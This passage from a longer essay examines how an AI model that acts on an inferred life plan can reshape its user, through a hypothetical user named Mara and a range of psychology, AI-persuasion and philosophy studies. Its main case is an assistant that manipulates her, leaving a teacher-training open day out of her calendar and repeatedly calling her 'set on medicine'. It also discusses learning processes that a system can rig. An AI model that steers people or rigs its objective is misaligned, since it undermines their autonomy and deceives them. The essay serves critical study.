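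Armstrong and colleagues look for learning processes without this flaw. They call a process *unriggable* if no policy changes what the system will learn on average, but this condition is too weak. Suppose a coin toss assigns a chess program to white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. If it can swap the rewards for the two colours before the toss, each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, but the program is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier. They therefore prefer a stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, under which the system learns only facts about the world that its actions cannot alter.

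One way to remove the system's incentive to change the plan is to have it serve the plan the person would have had without it. A program that must maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it must instead maximise what somebody would have written had the program never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. For Mara, the target would be the plan she would have had without the assistant. Nobody can observe that plan, and serving it has the same drawback as the natural shifts objective, because the assistant could never adopt an aim that it had helped her discover.

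Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Mara modifies the process whenever she corrects her plan. If she lost that ability, the assistant would have no corrections to steer, but she would also have no way to tell it that she wants to teach.

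## Evidence that people change to fit a description of themselves

An objective that rewards an assistant for changing Mara affects her only if the assistant can change her. Some of its means are practical, such as the shifts it books. It also keeps telling her what sort of person she is, and psychologists have studied the effects of this since at least the 1970s.

In the 1990s the philosopher Ian Hacking called the general phenomenon *looping effects*. Experts sort people into kinds, the people learn of the classification and react to it, and the experts may then have to revise their account of what such people are like. One of Hacking's main cases was multiple personality, where the diagnosis and the patients' behaviour changed together over time. He thought people could grow into a label, but could also resist it or change what it means. So a looping effect could make Mara either more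 or less like the assistant's description.

A description could change Mara in several ways. She might conclude from her four Saturdays on the ward that she must want to be a doctor, much as she would judge a stranger by their actions. Psychologists call this *self-perception*. She might like the sound of "someone set on medicine" and try to live up to it. Her aunt might hear the description and start sending anatomy books, and Mara might respond to being treated as a future doctor. Or the assistant might leave a teaching open day out of her calendar, and she might then apply to medical school without seeing herself any differently.

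We hardly need an experiment to show that people can lose options, because Mara can't attend an open day she never hears about, but we do need experiments to show the other effects. The most useful ones are those where researchers picked the description at random. A random description isn't based on anything about the person, so if people come to match it, the description must have changed them. These experiments apply Biggs's test, which is to imagine a different belief, to real people.

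### Calling children tidy

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders not to litter and to clean up after others. One group repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy, another heard that they should be, and a control group heard neither. Calling the children tidy changed their behaviour considerably more than urging them to be tidy. According to a Macmillan textbook, the children who were called tidy also showed the largest gain in using the wastebasket, and the children were tested again several weeks after the first tests.

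A second study tested the same approach with second graders in mathematics. Some children repeatedly heard that they were good at math, and others that they were motivated to do well. Both descriptions worked better than urging the children to do well or leaving them alone. However, children who heard neither description but received rewards for solving problems also did well.

Miller, Brickman and Bolen suggest that urging people to change often fails because it implies they are not yet what they should be. A description avoids this and also hides the attempt to persuade. Mara would probably argue if her assistant told her to become a doctor, but when it tells her that someone set on medicine needs eight hours of sleep, she is more likely to think about the sleep than to question whether she is set on medicine.

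Tidiness is an easy trait to encourage with a label, though, because nearly every child already knows that adults approve of it, and a ten-year-old has less reason than Mara to doubt what adults say. Labels can also affect adults. Three marketing researchers writing in The Conversation describe a classic study in which donors who were called "charitable" were more likely to give again than donors who were not.

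### Expectations over the telephone

A description can affect someone who never hears it. In *Social Perception and Interpersonal Behavior* (1977), the psychologists Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid had men talk by telephone to women they had not met. Before the call, each man received a photograph, supposedly of the woman he would speak to. The researchers had chosen at random whether it showed an attractive or an unattractive woman, and the women did not know about the photographs.

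Judges then listened to recordings of only the women's side of the conversation. They found the women whose partners believed them attractive friendlier and more sociable. The men had treated these women more warmly, and the women had responded in kind. Each man could have concluded that he had judged his partner correctly from her picture.

Mara's assistant could start a similar process by telling the hospital's volunteer coordinator that she is applying to medical school. The coordinator might then introduce her to doctors and give her more interesting work, and Mara might become more enthusiastic about the ward. The telephone experiment shows only that one person's belief about another can change how the other behaves during a short call. It did not test whether the women thought of themselves differently the next day.

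### Advertisements as descriptions

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, asked whether people treat a decision by software as a description of themselves. They ran four studies with behaviourally targeted advertisements, which companies choose for a person based on that person's online activity.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one experiment with 188 students. After ten minutes of browsing, all the students saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant that served "sophisticated" American food. The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes and that they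 would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students in the age and gender group were no more interested in the voucher than those given no reason.

In another experiment, an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product made people see themselves as greener if they believed their browsing had prompted it. It also made them more likely to donate to an environmental cause, so the effect went beyond the product. Similarly, a suggested admissions article could make Mara more willing to accept a ward shift.

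Summers and colleagues found that a label worked only if people could plausibly connect it with their own past behaviour. Advertisements for outdoor products did not change the self-image or behaviour of people with no interest in the outdoors. In their article for The Conversation, the researchers present this as good news for anyone worried that advertisements could make them believe all sorts of things about themselves.

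It is less reassuring for Mara. If her assistant called her a born accountant, she would probably dismiss it, but her record contains good evidence for both medicine and teaching, so either of those labels would be plausible. As an assistant gets better at inference, it will make fewer absurd guesses, and a larger share of its wrong guesses will be plausible enough for people to accept.

Openness about the source of a label may not help either. The effect depended on people knowing that the advertiser had used their behaviour, and Summers and colleagues suspect that the small icon on targeted advertisements may help cause it. An assistant that says "I inferred this from your calendar" is being honest, but it might also give the inference more authority.

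Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, describes a 2018 study by French that is even closer to Mara's situation. French found that career recommendations based on women's whole Facebook history influenced how the women saw themselves. Petro's own experiment, with 120 people, found some support for the idea that unflattering advertisements can also temporarily change people's self-image. She had expected the effect to come from a feeling of being observed, but her data did not support that.

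People may even try to justify a mistaken description. Petro cites a 2018 study by Eslami and colleagues in which participants looked at interests an advertising system had wrongly assigned to them. Many tried to find reasons for the errors instead of calling the system wrong. The participants who accepted validating strivings from Tempo without checking the evidence may have done something similar.

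### Descriptions that people write themselves

Mara's application essays also describe her, and she has to present them as her own. Petro reviews experiments on how presenting oneself in a certain way changes one's view of oneself. In one, from 1994, Schlenker and colleagues asked participants to prepare in writing for an interview in which they would present themselves in a certain way. Participants changed their view of themselves to match only if they believed the interview would take place. Gonzales and Hancock (2008) found a similar shift in people who presented themselves publicly in a blog post, even though nobody replied. In later studies, confirming feedback made the shift larger, and some shift occurred whether the feedback came from a person or a computer.

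An application essay has a real audience and may lead to a real interview, so these experiments suggest that writing one could strengthen Mara's commitment to medicine. But participants in those experiments wrote their own words, while Mara's assistant drafts hers. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) tested AI rewrites that added a new perspective to people's first-person accounts of their situations. On a five-point scale, participants rated the rewritten text an average of 1.29 points lower for how well it matched their current self. They then softened assertive or overly positive wording to bring the text closer to how they felt.

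The same participants tended to find the rewrites closer to the person they hoped to be. That makes the result harder to apply to an admissions essay, which is supposed to describe someone the applicant has not yet become. Mara might correct a sentence that exaggerates how she feels about tutoring but keep one that claims she has always wanted to be a doctor.

### An algorithm that knew nothing

Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, gave people advice from a fictitious algorithm. Participants first answered personality questions and received a report on their character. Everyone got the same vaguely worded report, but on average they rated its accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

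In the first experiment, 441 people then looked at photographs of eight invented politicians, for two seconds each, and said how willing they would be to vote for them. For half the participants, four of the politicians had a badge that labelled them more than 90% compatible with the participant. These participants preferred the politicians with badges by 0.56 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Participants who saw no badges had no preference between those four politicians and the other four.

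Agudo and Matute rotated which politicians had the badges, so the recommendations contained no information about anyone. The experiment passes Biggs's test because people would have preferred different politicians if the badges had been assigned differently.

A second experiment, with 218 people, replaced the badges with a hidden method, showing some faces several times beforehand to make them familiar. The difference was only 0.11 of a standard deviation, too small to rule out chance. Two further experiments added dating choices, and the style of persuasion that worked better depended on whether people were choosing politicians or dates.

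These choices had no consequences for participants, and seeing a face for two seconds gave them little basis for disagreeing with a badge. Mara knows far more about medicine and teaching than these participants knew about the politicians. The experiment does show that an empty but flattering personality report was enough for people to take the algorithm's advice seriously.

### Personalised arguments and advice

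Current language models can relate an argument to a person's life. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested this with 240 people and GPT-5.4. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with the AI, and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that were about equally good investments and assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend.

For half the participants, the AI connected every argument to their work, age, household, income, location or values. It might say they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The recommended ranking and the evidence for it were the same for both halves. With this personal framing, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. The framing also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking. Adapting the AI's tone to the participant's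 personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

The AI's position did not depend on the person, so the personal details made its advice sound better suited to them without improving it. Mara's assistant does much the same when it recommends a flat near the hospital because she is set on medicine.

Participants who got the personal framing noticed it and said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than the others did. A developer who looked only at satisfaction ratings would have missed the effect. It occurred despite the participants' awareness and the AI's occasional reminders to everyone that the decision was theirs. However, re-ranking three unfamiliar stocks after one conversation is a much smaller change than switching careers.

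*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. This suggests that much of the 75.6% reflects how readily people report following any suggestion.

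People followed career advice at the lowest rate of the three subjects, 64.8%, compared with 73.0% for health advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear sign that people followed advice less when more was at stake. Younger people were more likely to follow it.

Giving the model personal information raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger with commercial assistants, which may remember hundreds of conversations, whereas their model had only a questionnaire. All these figures are self-reported, so they may be inaccurate or reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear. Discussing a personal problem with the AI did no more for people's well-being after two to three weeks than discussing hobbies.

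The trial also can't show whether people would have followed the opposite advice. If someone already planned to ask for a promotion and the AI encouraged them to, they would count as having followed its advice.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments show what AI can do to people under chosen conditions, but not how often those effects occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere estimated that frequency from 1.5 million conversations with Claude in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a user will come away with false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

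The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. When users handed over decisions or actions that involved their values, the subject was most often personal relationships, followed by careers.

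In some of the conversations, a user suggested something, such as having a special spiritual identity, and Claude confirmed it. The user then built on the confirmation and asked for more. Most conversations with a notable risk of false beliefs escalated in this way. These users supplied the description themselves, whereas Mara's assistant wrote the description of her, but in both cases the AI's agreement becomes part of the evidence for the description.

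Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, typically with comments such as "It wasn't me." But users who had visibly adopted false beliefs gave more approval than average, and most of them expressed no regret. Regret depends on noticing a mismatch, so Mara may have no complaint if she comes to believe that she has always wanted to be a doctor.

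The researchers then tested a *preference model*, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. But on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how often such replies appeared, so it gave users little protection.

A person can be at risk in this sense without being harmed, as when a patient relies on a doctor who serves them well. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. Users appeared to act against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and to adopt false beliefs in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people seldom return to a conversation to report that they regret it. They found no clear case of a user taking on a value judgment that was not their own. That kind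 of harm is the closest to Mara's and the least likely to show up within one conversation.

The study rated each conversation separately, so it provides limited evidence about slow changes. It would treat a year of Mara's life as several hundred exchanges about sleep, rent and organic chemistry, and the rating model would probably label nearly all of them harmless.

### People who reject the description

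*Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self-Concept* (García-Arch, Sabio-Albert and Fuentemilla, 2025) provides some of the best evidence of resistance. In the first of its four experiments, students recorded themselves talking about their personality. They later rated themselves on 40 traits and, after each one, saw what they believed was the average rating from three people who had heard the recording. A computer program had generated these ratings. The students then rated themselves again.

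García-Arch and colleagues found that agreement with a person's existing self-image had a strong effect on whether they accepted feedback, while praise had only a moderate one. Someone who doesn't see herself as sociable will tend to discount feedback that others see her that way, even though it is a compliment. Earlier experiments of this kind had concluded that people accept praise and ignore criticism, but they hadn't separated praise from agreement. Most people already think well of themselves, so praise usually agrees with what they believe.

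This fits the advertising studies, in which implausible labels had no effect. It should protect people from descriptions that clash with how they see themselves. If Mara had firmly decided on teaching, for example, she might ignore the assistant. It would give less protection to someone who already sees herself as both a possible doctor and a possible teacher, because neither description clashes. These experiments were about personality traits, so applying their results to career plans is a reasonable guess.

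Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, observed people accepting and rejecting an AI's description of them. Their software used 90 days of work messages and meeting transcripts from each of 20 employees to score how they communicated. The employees also scored themselves, then compared the two sets of scores trait by trait, with excerpts from their own conversations as evidence. In 215 of these comparisons, the scores differed and the employee reached a clear decision. Employees kept their own score in 142 cases, compromised in 42 and adopted the software's score in 31, so they moved toward the software's score about a third of the time.

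Some of this was probably learning. One participant who had claimed not to make people laugh changed their mind after seeing evidence of jokes. Other changes are harder to interpret. On a five-point scale, the software scored participants an average of 1.39 points higher for structured communication than they had scored themselves. Its ranking of participants on this trait also did not match their self-ratings, though 20 people are too few to measure this well. One participant still decided to "bump myself up" on the trait after reading the examples. Participants may have been too modest, or the software may have rated everyone too high and some of them believed it.

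Personalisation can also put people off. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. After the first day, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know someone too soon can feel presumptuous. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so different instructions to the models may explain the result. By the fifth day the gap narrowed considerably.

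Neither personalised version changed people's *self-efficacy*, their belief that they can manage things. But people who used the version with memory, or the one with no personal information, ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. This could matter to Mara because those are the people most likely to tell her that she becomes visibly enthusiastic when she talks about tutoring.

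### Effects that fade

Many experiments on labels and self-presentation measure the *working self-concept*, a term Petro takes from earlier psychologists for the part of a person's self-knowledge that is active at a given moment. It changes with the situation. A student who feels sophisticated after seeing an advertisement may feel ordinary again a few hours later. The core self-concept is more stable, and a life plan presumably depends more on it.

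*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people are shown a description of themselves repeatedly. The researchers used AI to put each participant's face onto the body of a fitter person performing the exercises well, and showed participants these videos of an ideal self as they trained. In a one-week experiment with 28 people, the videos improved performance, while motivational messages in a clone of the participant's own voice had no significant effect. A four-week study then compared the videos with a control condition among 31 people. Participants who saw the videos kept performing at a higher level, but they improved more slowly after about two weeks.

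In interviews, participants described getting used to the videos. He and colleagues also concluded that participants had taken the ideal self on as their own goal by then, and no longer needed the video to pursue it. If so, a measurement of the video's day-to-day effect would show it fading just as the change in the person was becoming stable. The samples were small, though, and fitness gains usually slow down anyway. Participants had also picked the body type they wanted, so the AI was helping them toward an ideal that they had chosen. (Whether growing into an image of oneself can be a form of self-creation is a question about autonomy.)

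Mara's assistant would repeat its description of her for years, and she might well stop noticing it. But the commitments she had already made because of it would remain after it stopped influencing her.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have followed the whole process in Mara's story. To do that, researchers would need a system that infers people's long-term aims and acts on those aims for months. They would then need to compare what those people want at the end with what similar people who didn't use the system want.

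Each existing study leaves out an important part of the process by which an AI system acting on an inferred plan could change a person. Sapkota and colleagues inferred participants' strivings but showed them to participants only at the end of the week. French's study of career recommendations measured how women saw themselves, not which careers they went on to pursue. Luettgau and colleagues checked what people had done weeks later, but their model gave advice in a single conversation and was not acting on an inferred plan. A study by He and colleagues followed people for a month as they worked toward an ideal, but the participants had picked that ideal themselves.

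So the slope in the earlier retraining example, which measures how strongly the assistant influences people, is still a guess. The experiments make a slope above zero plausible, particularly for undecided people, but they give no basis for choosing between the 0.6 in that example and 0.1, at which retraining would raise the share who apply only from 20% to about 22%.

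## When reshaping a person toward a plan violates their autonomy

Mara is now 35 and works as a hospital doctor. She enjoys the work and would choose it again. Suppose that without the assistant she would have become a science teacher, though nobody in her life could know this. Over the years it booked her ward shifts, drafted her essays and kept calling her "someone set on medicine". It never told her anything false, but it left a teacher-training open day out of her calendar because people who went to such days were less likely to apply to medical school.

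It would be hard to show that the assistant harmed her, since her life is going well. A more promising complaint is that it infringed her *autonomy*, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires, and autonomy concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Nobody stopped Mara from doing what she wanted, so the complaint has to be about how she came to want it. It rests on four premises:

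1. The assistant changed what Mara aims at.
2. Its model of her explains the change, and reasons that she weighed do not.
3. She could not readily see or resist what it was doing.
4. Changing someone's aims in this way infringes their autonomy, even if they now endorse the result.

### What the assistant did to her aims

The example assumes that Mara's aims became different from what they would have been without the system. This would be hard to establish for a real user, since no study has measured how far an assistant can shift someone's career. Preventing a change that would otherwise have happened, as in lock-in, would also count as reshaping.

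Mara was undecided at 24, so perhaps the assistant gave her an aim rather than replacing one. This is a weak defence, because an undecided person has more to lose from a push than someone who has already made up her mind. A better defence is that her deepest aim never changed. If she always wanted to help people understand their bodies, and now does so with patients every day, the assistant changed only the means.

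Whether her own reasons explain the change depends on how the assistant influenced her. If it had told her that her region was short of doctors and that her chemistry marks were good enough, and she had decided to apply after a month's thought, it would have been an ordinary adviser. But suppose it sent her forty articles about medicine and two about teaching, all accurate. She weighed what she read, and her reasons explain why medicine appealed to her, but they may not explain why she chose it over teaching. If she would have become a teacher had the assistant guessed teaching and sent the opposite mix, then its guess decided between the two careers.

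Some philosophers hold that people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls this the reasons-responsive conception. Mara may have judged well from the reasons she saw, but the assistant had narrowed that range.

A developer could answer, with some truth, that the model reflects Mara's reasons because it was built from her own behaviour. But in the earlier calculation, her actions alone gave medicine a probability of only about 55%, and the careers of other hospital technicians raised this to 83%. The assistant can learn something about Mara from what other technicians do, but their choices aren't among her reasons for becoming a doctor.

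People also acquire many aims without weighing anything. Someone who moves to the coast for a job may end up devoted to sailing, and nobody has infringed her autonomy. So the complaint also needs the premise that Mara couldn't see or resist the influence, and the evidence for this is mixed. She saw the ward shifts in her calendar and could have deleted them, but she couldn't see that an open day was missing. The phrase "someone set on medicine" was visible, but it appeared in sentences about sleep and rent, where she had little reason to dispute it.

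Disputing it would also have been difficult. *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* points out that if a friend calls you introverted, you can ask why, but if a technology company does, you may not know what data it used or be able to follow its method. The same article notes that software has an advantage, because nobody needs to feel guilty about rejecting its description of them. Mara might have found it easier to tell her assistant that it was wrong about her than to tell her mother.

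The autonomy complaint is therefore strong for the open day, moderate for the label and weak for the shifts, so it doesn't establish that everything the assistant did to encourage her was wrong.

Reshaping a person can also violate their autonomy without anyone having intended the result. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* distinguishes two explanations of what goes wrong when one person manipulates another. On *bypassing* views, the problem is that the influence goes around the victim's capacities for judgment. On *manipulator-focused* views, it matters that another agent is steering the victim. If the assistant learned to omit open days because this improved its score, there may be no manipulator in the ordinary sense, but the assistant still bypassed Mara's judgment.

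### Her approval at 35

The remaining premise is that Mara's approval doesn't settle the matter. The best-known reason to think it does comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this desire didn't move him. A willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he didn't want the craving to move him. He still takes it freely, because he does want the craving to move him.

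Mara passes this test easily. She wants to practise medicine, she is glad that she wants to, and, unlike an addict, she could stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes makes no difference on a strict account of this kind.

Critics find this hard to accept. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth became kind through years of effort. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who has trained himself to be wholeheartedly cruel. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, approves of this desire on reflection, and kills him. Many people deny that she acted freely, although she satisfies Frankfurt's conditions. The psychologists produced both the desire and her approval of it, so her approval is not an independent check. Mara's approval has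 a milder version of this problem, because she judges medicine by standards she formed during eleven years on the path the assistant chose.

Cyr defends Frankfurt by arguing that nobody chooses the character they start life with, so if an unchosen character ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. Cyr uses a similar argument elsewhere against all views on which a person's history can determine whether they are morally responsible. Mara's case also differs from Beth's in ways that favour the assistant. Mara kept most of her values, changed over years rather than overnight, and had many chances to object.

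But Frankfurt did not think that a person's approval frees everyone else from responsibility. In a footnote, he imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both of them may then be fully responsible for his taking the drug. So Mara's career can be her own while her assistant's developer is still responsible for how she came to it. Frankfurt's account is plausible for Mara at 35, but it offers little guidance on how the assistant should have treated her at 24.

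### How she came to want it

The philosopher John Christman made a person's history part of the test for autonomy. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

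We can apply this test by asking how Mara would have reacted if someone had shown her the assistant's log when she was 25. She would have read that the assistant left out the open day to make her more likely to apply to medical school. Her desire to be a doctor fails the test if she would have been furious and gone to the next open day. It passes if she would have laughed and said she had no time for open days anyway.

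Christman later revised the test, as Quante (2013) explains in *Autonomous by Default*. The new test is whether a person would be alienated from a basic value or commitment if she reflected critically, and without distortion, on how it arose. She is alienated from it if she feels and judges that it cannot remain part of an acceptable story of her life.

The two versions can give different answers about Mara. At 25 she might have resisted, while at 35 she might read the same log, feel briefly annoyed and go back to a job she loves. Under the later version, she is then autonomous unless something has distorted her reflection. Her reflection may be distorted, because she is judging whether medicine fits the story of her life, which the assistant helped shape for eleven years.

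Quante worries instead that the revised test is too easy to pass. Christman has to limit the test to *deep* alienation, because everyone has some inner conflict. That leaves a wide area between deep alienation and wholehearted endorsement. Mara might feel a pang every September when the schools reopen, and we could not use the test to decide how much that matters. Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous until someone raises a specific challenge. This suits Mara's case. The fact that software once influenced her career does not entitle her colleagues to question it, but the log entry about the open day would be a good reason to ask.

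### Independence and options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a person needs three things to be part author of her own life: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show why options matter, he imagined a man trapped in a pit who has enough food to live but can decide nothing more important than when to eat and sleep. Raz treats manipulation as a different problem because it can distort how a person chooses among her options without removing any of them.

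Even without the open day, Mara could have become a doctor, stayed in the laboratory or looked up teacher training herself, so her range of options was probably adequate. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* for a more demanding standard, which asks whether a person's options are optimal. By that standard, making it harder for her to find the career that might have suited her best could matter even though many good ones remained.

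The assistant more clearly violated Mara's independence. It controlled what she learned about one option to influence her choice, without her knowledge. Her later success does not undo that. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, a claim *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers too strong. Even if he was right, the fact that medicine is plainly good doesn't show that Mara lost nothing of value, because teaching is also good, and Raz thought autonomy was for choosing between good lives.

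In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences formed this way *adaptive*. They arise without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to be content with what is possible. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied preferences would find no loss in the fox's situation, and Elster thought this was a serious defect in utilitarianism.

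The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a more troubling example, of a woman raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men. When she reflects on her life, she sincerely judges it to be good, but the arrangement she was raised in formed that judgment.

Suppose Mara missed the deadline for teacher training and decided a week later that she had never really wanted to teach. That would look like sour grapes, and the assistant would have caused it by concealing an option that was open to her. One way to check is to use Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning. An adapted preference tends to reverse when the option returns, while a preference based on experience tends to last. If someone offered Mara a funded training place at 35 and her old interest came back at once, she had probably adapted. If she considered it seriously and still preferred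 medicine, she may have learned that medicine suits her. The check is imperfect, because a mortgage, patients who depend on her and eleven years of training could also keep her in medicine.

None of this makes Mara's present life inauthentic. Frankfurt's test and Christman's later one mostly support her claim that it is hers. But a life can be a person's own and she can still have a complaint about how someone got her into it. If Mara's mother had hidden a letter inviting Mara to the open day, most people would say she had wronged her daughter, even if Mara forgave her at once.

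### What a plan cannot anticipate

The assistant served an inferred plan. The philosopher Charles Larmore doubts that living by a plan is a good ideal, even when the plan is correct. In *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999), he argued against the view, held by Rawls and a much older tradition, that a good life carries out a rational plan. He thinks that much of what makes life good comes unexpectedly, and that people may have had no reason to want it beforehand.

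Suppose Mara started tutoring only because a neighbour's son was failing physics. She hadn't planned to tutor, but it became the best part of her week. Rawls could reply that a sensible plan is vague about the distant future and leaves room for surprises. That is a fair defence of the plans people keep in their heads, but a weaker defence of an assistant that scores progress toward medical school and treats every free Saturday as time for a ward shift.

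L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it recommend it, but they are vampires now, so you cannot tell from their enthusiasm whether it would suit you as you are. Ten years of medical training may be a little like this. Mara could not fully judge at 24 what being a doctor would be like for her, and her judgment as a doctor at 35 may reflect values she acquired in training.

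This weakens the evidence that the assistant's developer would like to draw from Mara's approval of the plan when she was young and her satisfaction with it now. That evidence still has some value, since Mara would have wanted to know if most doctors regretted their choice. Paul suggests that in such cases people can choose based partly on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. Mara can ask herself that, but the assistant cannot find the answer in her browsing history if she has never considered the question.

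In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard explains how people can work their way toward values they don't yet have. A student may take a music class because she hopes to come to love a kind of music that now mostly bores her. She sees only part of its value and expects to see more as she learns. Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning they anticipate a value the student cannot yet fully appreciate.

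Mara's visits to the teacher-training website may have been the start of an attempt to become more interested in teaching. A model that treats her behaviour as evidence of existing preferences would record a weak interest and give it little weight. It would then help her least when she was trying to strengthen that interest.

Callard's account also supports part of what happened to Mara. Aspiring people usually need teachers, and often someone else introduces them to the value. The assistant got Mara onto the ward, but she did the learning herself, over years of examinations and night shifts, so much of her present love of medicine is her own achievement. The people in He and colleagues' exercise study are a clearer case of self-creation, because they chose the ideal they trained toward. Growing into an image of oneself can be self-creation, provided the person has a real part in choosing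 the image and can reject it later, but Mara had no part in choosing the image of herself as "someone set on medicine".

Leuenberger (2024), in *Should you let AI tell you who you are*, objects mainly that an AI system that offers to tell people who they are treats identity as information to discover. Following existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre, she argues that people also create themselves by choosing who they are, and have a responsibility to do so. A person who always asks an AI system which music, career or politician she would like may eventually forget how to decide for herself. Leuenberger also worries that recommendations keep people as they are by steering them away from the unsuitable choices that make people change. For example, someone who moves to a city she dislikes may take up a new hobby because of it.

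She writes that profiling can gradually turn people into what the system predicted, as happens in Mara's story. She doesn't think this is inevitable, because designers could build systems that broaden people's horizons.

Her existentialist premise is demanding. Plenty of people take over a family farm or follow a friend into nursing without much self-creation, and it seems harsh to call this a moral failure. But the concern about losing skills doesn't depend on the premise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset those goals. It argues that individuals can lose some control to AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. An assistant could make Mara much better at achieving her goals while leaving her less able to reconsider them, and a productivity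 measure would record only the improvement.

An assistant might also help with self-creation. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that language models trained on a person's own writing could point out her changing values and help her think about what kind of person she wants to be. They acknowledge that models may not be able to do this well. Such a system could use the same records as Mara's assistant to show her that she writes more warmly about tutoring than about the ward, and leave her to decide what to make of it.

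### Treating her choice as a means

Stuart Russell proposes to remedy badly specified objectives by building machines that try to satisfy human preferences and remain uncertain about what those are. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) objects that such machines would value people's choices only as a means. Wright's argument follows Immanuel Kant, who held that human beings can act on moral reasons as well as on inclination, and that this capacity deserves respect for its own sake.

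Wright's example is a patient who refuses a treatment she knows would be good for her, because she fears the pain. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of her preferences over her whole life might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. If she strongly objects to manipulation, the machine would take that into account, but it would still treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A machine on Wright's model would respect her refusal first and then help her with the fear.

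A defender of Russell can say that most people care a lot about making their own decisions, so a machine that satisfies preferences would usually let them. Satisfying preferences and respecting autonomy lead to different actions when the machine is confident about what someone wants. In the earlier booking example, the assistant stopped asking Mara once it estimated a 99% chance that she wanted medicine, because it treated asking only as a way to get information. If her decision matters in itself, there is a reason to ask her even when the assistant can already predict her answer.

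Wright's alternative is difficult in practice because an assistant would have to tell a considered refusal from a moment of fear. When it cannot tell, it can at least treat the refusal as a decision and talk to her about it.

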